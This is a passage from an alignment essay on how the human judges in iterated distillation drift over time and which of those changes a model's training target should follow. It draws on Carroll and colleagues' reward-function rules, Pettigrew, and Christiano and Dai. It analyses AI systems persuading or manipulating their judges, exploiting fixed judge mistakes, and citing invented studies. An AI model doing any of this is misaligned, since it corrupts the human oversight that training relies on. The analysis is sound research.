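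Suppose there are 2,000 questions, 500 at each depth from 0 to 3, and each answer takes five minutes. Four full rounds require 8,000 answers, or about 17 working weeks for one judge. Sorting the questions by depth reduces this to 2,000 answers, or about four weeks. If the judge becomes stricter by half a point a month, the shift over the final rounds falls from about 2 points to about half a point. He should work short days, and the team should check him with frozen items at the start and end of the four weeks.

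A frozen copy of the judge could shorten this further. The team would train the copy on the judge's latest answers and let it run the last d + 1 rounds alone, which would take computing time instead of weeks. If the model has nearly settled by then, most of the subanswers will resemble those in the copy's training data. The copy would still reflect all the changes that earlier rounds had caused in the judge.

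| Option | Fatigue | Learning | Exposure to model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page workspaces | Little help unless workers also rest | Blocks memory of the task, not general lessons | Leaves slow changes in standards |
| New workers | Removes it | Removes lessons from the job | Removes exposure on the job, not elsewhere |
| Stored answers | Prevents it on repeated pages | Prevents change on repeated pages | Prevents change on repeated pages |
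| Frozen copy or AI judge | Adds none, but may have copied some | Stops it, including useful learning | Stops it, but the model can exploit fixed mistakes |
| Relative verdicts | Don't prevent careless errors | Cancel a higher bar, not new priorities | Cancel a higher bar, not new priorities |
| Correction with frozen items | Removes an average shift, not errors | Removes an even shift only | Removes an even shift, but misses convincing new mistakes |
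| Rejudging old answers | May add to it | Applies new lessons to old labels | Applies the changed standard to old labels |
| Weighting by age | No help if the latest labels are tired ones | Follows it | Follows it |
| Short final rounds with one judge | Helps if his hours are short | Limits change during those rounds | Limits new effects, keeps earlier ones |

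## Deciding which changes in judgement the model should follow

A team that freezes a copy of its first judge trains its models on different judgement from a team that gives recent labels more weight. Suppose a judge of transit designs changes in three ways between March and June. He is tired by Friday evening and lets weak forecasts through. He has learned that a common spreadsheet counts passengers twice if they change trains. And after months of reading the model's smoothly written reports, he accepts eight extra minutes of waiting where he used to accept five. If the team keeps the March judge, every later model repeats the double counting. Following the June judge avoids this error, but every later model also copies his Friday lapses and his new tolerance for waiting.

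### Keeping the first judge

The March judge had not yet read anything the model wrote, so no later model can change a target based on his judgements from then, however persuasive its answers become. A team that expects its models to become more persuasive than any person therefore has a good reason to base its standard on judgements made before those models existed.

The drawback is that HCH_0 has the March judge at every node, so a mistake he would never notice goes unnoticed throughout the tree. The copies do have far more time to think than he did, so they can reach conclusions he didn't. If he habitually asks where a forecast might be wrong, one copy may open the spreadsheet, find the error and report it to the copies above. But the copies will catch only mistakes that his existing habits would lead them to look for.

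Freezing can also harm the people the system serves. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its user's initial preferences and keeps acting on them. If the user approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would have come to question them later. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems can err both by changing people's values illegitimately and by preventing legitimate changes.

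### Letting the judge learn

The human in HCH has to decide which subquestions to ask, how far to trust each answer and when to stop, and nobody knows at the start how best to do this. People can learn it, but HCH describes one person at one moment. If HCH consults HCH, the result is HCH again, so a bigger tree never gives the judge a better way of working.

Logical induction is a theory of how beliefs should improve with longer thought. It treats the probability of a statement, such as an unproved mathematical claim, as a price in a market. Many simple strategies bet against the market, and those that bet well gain influence over later prices. Under the theory, a system is rational if no efficient strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one. Such a system provably gives its future opinions more weight than its present ones, and HCH has no comparable guarantee.

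In this picture, all the delegation inside HCH happens within a single day of the market, and learning happens between days. This suggests a variant of iterated distillation in which the models would track a judge who keeps getting better at using help, instead of approaching one fixed point. This is not yet a method, because it is unclear how to apply logical induction to a human. HCH can be defined from a person's answers alone, but logical induction depends on how the beliefs behind those answers are structured.

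Suppose the judge has two habits for checking forecasts. He trusts the operator's figure, and he compares it with past passenger counts. At first he gives the two habits equal weight. He later learns how ten forecasts turned out. Each time, using the first habit would have given a probability of 60% to what happened, and using the second would have given 80%. If he multiplies each habit's weight by these probabilities, comparing with past counts ends up with (0.8/0.6)^10, or about 18, times the weight of trusting the operator.

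The objection to trial and error is that it improves whatever the feedback measures, which may not be what the judge wanted. If the feedback is his own approval instead of a passenger count, the same arithmetic gives 18 to 1 in favour of a habit that merely produces reports he likes. A strategy could also bet well for a long time to gain influence and then misuse it. The theory's long-run guarantees allow this to happen a limited number of times along the way. In deliberation, by contrast, the person thinking decides at each step what counts as an improvement, but nothing guarantees that the thinking will succeed.

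The distinction between the two isn't sharp, because a careful thinker also gives more weight to ideas that have predicted well. A team could also use logical induction as a standard for changing one's mind without running anything like a market. Still, the objection is much stronger for values than for facts, because next year's passenger counts can correct a forecast but can't show whether eight extra minutes of waiting is acceptable.

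### Following only the changes people endorse

Christiano has since argued for a position between these two. In *decoupling deliberation from competition*, he contrasts the pressures that make people good at winning with the thinking that leads them to views they really believe. He wants people to have "the time, space, and safety to grow and change" as they choose. He proposes that AI systems do the competing, such as earning money and keeping their users safe, while the users separately work out what they want. The users' values may change a great deal, but should do so through their own reflection.

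Changes caused by persuasion are hard to classify as ones the model should or shouldn't follow. Alice can't think a question through properly without talking to Bob, but talking to him also gives him a chance to manipulate her. Christiano writes that building AI that tries to do what its users want doesn't solve this problem, and that he isn't sure there is a clean answer.

Wei Dai, whose comments partly inspired the essay, is more pessimistic. He suspects that human deliberation has come this far only because societies that reasoned badly had to adopt better habits or lose to their rivals. People also use beliefs to show what kind of person they are, so standards of reasoning may drift like fashions once that competition ends. He guesses that bad deliberation will destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that about 10% will be lost to failures that the wisest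 people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones.

Christiano and Dai disagree about whether people recover from bad ideas. Christiano sees little evidence of widespread, permanent backsliding. His main worry about the easier failures is that people will lock in a poor view before they have had time to drop it, and he would consider restricting some of the binding commitments that AI makes possible. Dai answers that he can already see severe backsliding around him and asks what mechanism would make people recover, but neither of them names one. Their percentages are guesses about the whole human future, so we can infer little from them about a judge of transit designs.

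The proposal is also hard to apply to iterated distillation. A team can't shield the judge from the model, because amplification consists of reading the model's answers. It could instead keep a second group of people away from the model and ask them to review any change in the judge's standards. Christiano worries about locking in a view too early, which is a reason to keep old labels and models so that a later team can undo a decision.

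Any review of a change in judgement has to ask what caused it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes this point about people whose moral preferences shift over time. If later answers reflect better-formed preferences, an AI system should follow them, and a method that reweights the data may be suitable. If people are merely inconsistent, training should be robust to noise instead. The answers alone don't show which approach is right.

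*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a way to limit an AI system's influence without first classifying each change as good or bad. It compares how a person's preferences would develop with the AI system and with a reference system, then caps the difference at each step and in total. In the earlier invented experiment, judges who worked with the model accepted 8 percentage points fewer of the frozen items than judges who didn't. With a cap of 5 points, that difference would have been a signal for the team to slow down. But the same cap would also have stopped a model whose useful teaching caused the 8-point difference, and it would have allowed a 4-point difference caused entirely by manipulation.

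### Eight ways to score a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues put the problem into mathematics. In a standard Markov decision process, a system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a single reward function scores the step. They add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. An action can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function:

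R_θ(state, action, next state)

The same step can therefore have several scores. If one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every θ that the person could reach, nobody has to choose between those scores. Otherwise the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide whose scores count. Recording θ as part of the state doesn't help with that decision. Likewise, describing the judge as one function of question and history gives each history a definite target, but the team still has to choose a history.

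In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob can become a conspiracy theorist. He now scores being shown conspiracy material at −100, but once it has won him over, he scores it at +100. A system that adds up the score he gives at each step gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps by showing him the material, more than it would get by leaving him alone. The same scores could describe a reluctant pupil who comes to love mathematics. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not be enough to identify the right answer.

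They compare eight rules for deciding whose scores to use:

| Rule | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early views, and can still change the person |
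| Natural shifts | Those the person would have come to give without the AI | Gives up on AI helping people improve, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose that version |
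| ParetoUD | All reachable versions, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Initial reward can lead a system to change people's preferences, which is surprising because a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps him at it because only the original Derek's scores count. A team that keeps the March judge's standard could similarly end up changing the people who use the system.

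ParetoUD is their own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the total reward expected on θ's scores. Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that no other can improve on for some version of the person without making things worse for another. Suppose that inaction scores 0 for every version of the transit judge (these numbers are invented). Explaining the double counting scores 3 with the March judge and 8 with the June judge, so it passes. Reports that make long waits sound pleasant score −4 and 9, so they fail. This looks right until we add a third version of the judge, who has come to distrust all statistics and scores the explanation at −1. If he could ever turn into that person, the explanation fails too. Every version has a veto, including those whose opinion nobody would want.

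Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive rule, and that designers have to choose between being too cautious and making difficult judgements about what influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem. They assume throughout that the designer knows the person's reward functions and how they change, but a real team has to estimate both.

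### What philosophers say about changing selves

People face the same problem in their own lives. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and a job in conservation. She values conformity only slightly more than making her own decisions, so police work would frustrate her now because it leaves very little room for such decisions. But people's values tend to adapt to their work, and if hers did, she would be marginally happier in the police than in conservation.

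Pettigrew treats a person as something like a company whose members are past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. The value of an option is a weighted average of what each self thinks of the outcome:

U(option) = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here Uᵢ is the value that self i gives the outcome and αᵢ is that self's weight. Suppose the cheaper transit line is worth −3 to the March judge and 5 to the June judge. With equal weights the average is 1, so the team builds it. If the March judge gets 70% of the weight, the weighted average is −0.6, so the team doesn't build it.

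Pettigrew suggests that the weights should depend on how closely two selves are connected, through shared values, shared memories and beliefs, or sacrifices one made for the other. None of these directly concerns whether somebody manipulated the later self. Manipulation might weaken the connection by changing what the person values, but an excellent education could do the same.

He averages the person's values but has them decide using only their present beliefs. This suggests a useful division for iterated distillation. The team could follow the June judge on how to count passengers and still give the March judge a say in how much waiting is acceptable. The division fails when persuasion changes the judge's beliefs. A judge who believes an invented statistic about long trains may rate a design differently even though his values haven't changed.

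Pettigrew also explains why it isn't enough that the June judge is glad to have changed. A reader choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel might know that whichever she reads will absorb her so much that she will be glad she chose it. That gladness can't settle the choice, because she would feel it either way. Similarly, a judge who has spent six months reading fluent reports may be glad of his new standards, but a judge who had spent those months reading blunt reports might be glad of his too.

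The earlier self's judgement has limits too. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and that these experiences may also change what people care about. Somebody who has never had a child, for example, can't fully judge the life of a parent in advance. The March judge may be in a similar position when a team asks him what he would think after reading 500 transit reports.

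### A test that asks both judges

One possible rule is to accept a change in judgement if the later judge endorses it and the earlier judge, shown the reasons, would endorse it too. This rule is derived here and comes from none of the works named above. It is less strict than ParetoUD because only two versions of the judge have a veto, and the earlier one hears the reasons before deciding.

The team shows the tired judge his Friday evening verdicts after he has had a weekend off. He says he should not have accepted the weak forecasts, so the team throws out those labels and has him judge the reports again. The team waits until he has rested because a tired judge may confirm his verdicts so that he can go home.

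The correction of the spreadsheet error passes for both the June judge and the March judge. Suppose 10,000 people travel, 2,000 of them change trains once, and the spreadsheet reports 12,000 passengers because it counts those 2,000 twice. The June judge can explain the error in one sentence, and the March judge could check the explanation by adding up the figures himself. The team accepts the change and has the old forecasts judged again. If the questions are well-founded, the correction needs up to d + 1 rounds to reach every answer that depends on it.

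The June judge says the eight-minute wait seems reasonable, but when the team asks why, he can offer only phrases he has been reading, such as "a short and comfortable pause". Put in plain words, these reasons give the March judge nothing he didn't know when he set the limit at five minutes, so he would reject the longer wait. The team therefore keeps the old standard for waiting while it accepts the new one for counting. It has to apply the rule to each change separately because the June judge is right about counting but not about waiting.

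The team can't consult the judge as he was in March, so it needs a substitute. It can ask him before round 1 to write down what would change his mind, such as a survey in which passengers choose lower fares over shorter waits. It can consult a frozen copy of him, though a copy trained on ratings may respond to arguments quite differently than he would. Or it can recruit people who judged as he did in March and haven't read the model's reports. Suppose eight of ten recruits accept the longer wait after seeing the June judge's reasons, but only three of another ten accept it without seeing them. The reasons seem to have some effect, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 7% of the time, so the team should ask more people.

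### Where the test goes wrong

The most serious failure is persuasion that would have worked on the earlier judge as well. Suppose the June judge believes that longer trains never cause delays, because the model cited a convincing study that doesn't exist. He endorses the change and gives the study as his reason, and the March judge believes it too. Both judges approve, so the false belief becomes part of the target. A good false argument can fool a judge even when he hears it for the first time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no long history with the model either, and they accepted many more of its wrong answers after it was trained.

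The team can make the test harder to fool by checking every factual claim in the reasons and paying somebody to argue against the change before the earlier judge decides. These steps would catch the invented study if the checker looks for it. They protect less against a one-sided choice of true facts, and not at all against a "universal answer" that convinces whoever reads it, including the checker.

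With a value judgement, it isn't clear what would count as a failure. If there is a correct answer about how much waiting is fair, both judges can endorse the wrong one, so their agreement is only evidence that they are right. If the right answer is whatever the judge would accept after enough thought, agreement counts for much more, but someone still has to decide which kinds of thought are allowed. A judge might accept an eight-minute wait after hearing first from the city treasurer, but only a five-minute wait after hearing first from a passenger with a bad hip.

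The test can also reject real learning. After hundreds of reports, an experienced judge may sense that a forecast is wrong before he can say why. Because he has no reasons to show, the earlier judge rejects the change. For questions with known answers, the team can show the earlier judge a record of results instead. If the later judge catches 80 of 100 hidden errors where the earlier one caught 60, the earlier judge may agree to trust him without understanding how he does it. The team can't do this for questions about values, because there are no such results to show.

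A stubborn judge causes a related problem. If the March judge thinks that people who use buses don't deserve comfort, and no argument would change his mind, his veto preserves this prejudice for as long as the process runs. The team could replace or overrule him, but then it would be choosing the target based on its own values.

Finally, the outcome depends on which earlier judge the team asks. Suppose the accepted wait rises by half a minute per round, from five minutes to eight in six rounds. Each judge might approve the latest half-minute, although the judge of round 1 would have rejected the full three minutes. Comparing every round with the first judge prevents this gradual change, but it would also block a long education in which each lesson makes sense only to someone who has learned the one before. The team could make both comparisons and look closely at any change that the previous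 judge approves and the first judge rejects. If the reasons are still in dispute after that, the system can report that the more expensive line is better if the limit is five minutes and the cheaper one is better if it is eight, and leave the choice to the passengers.
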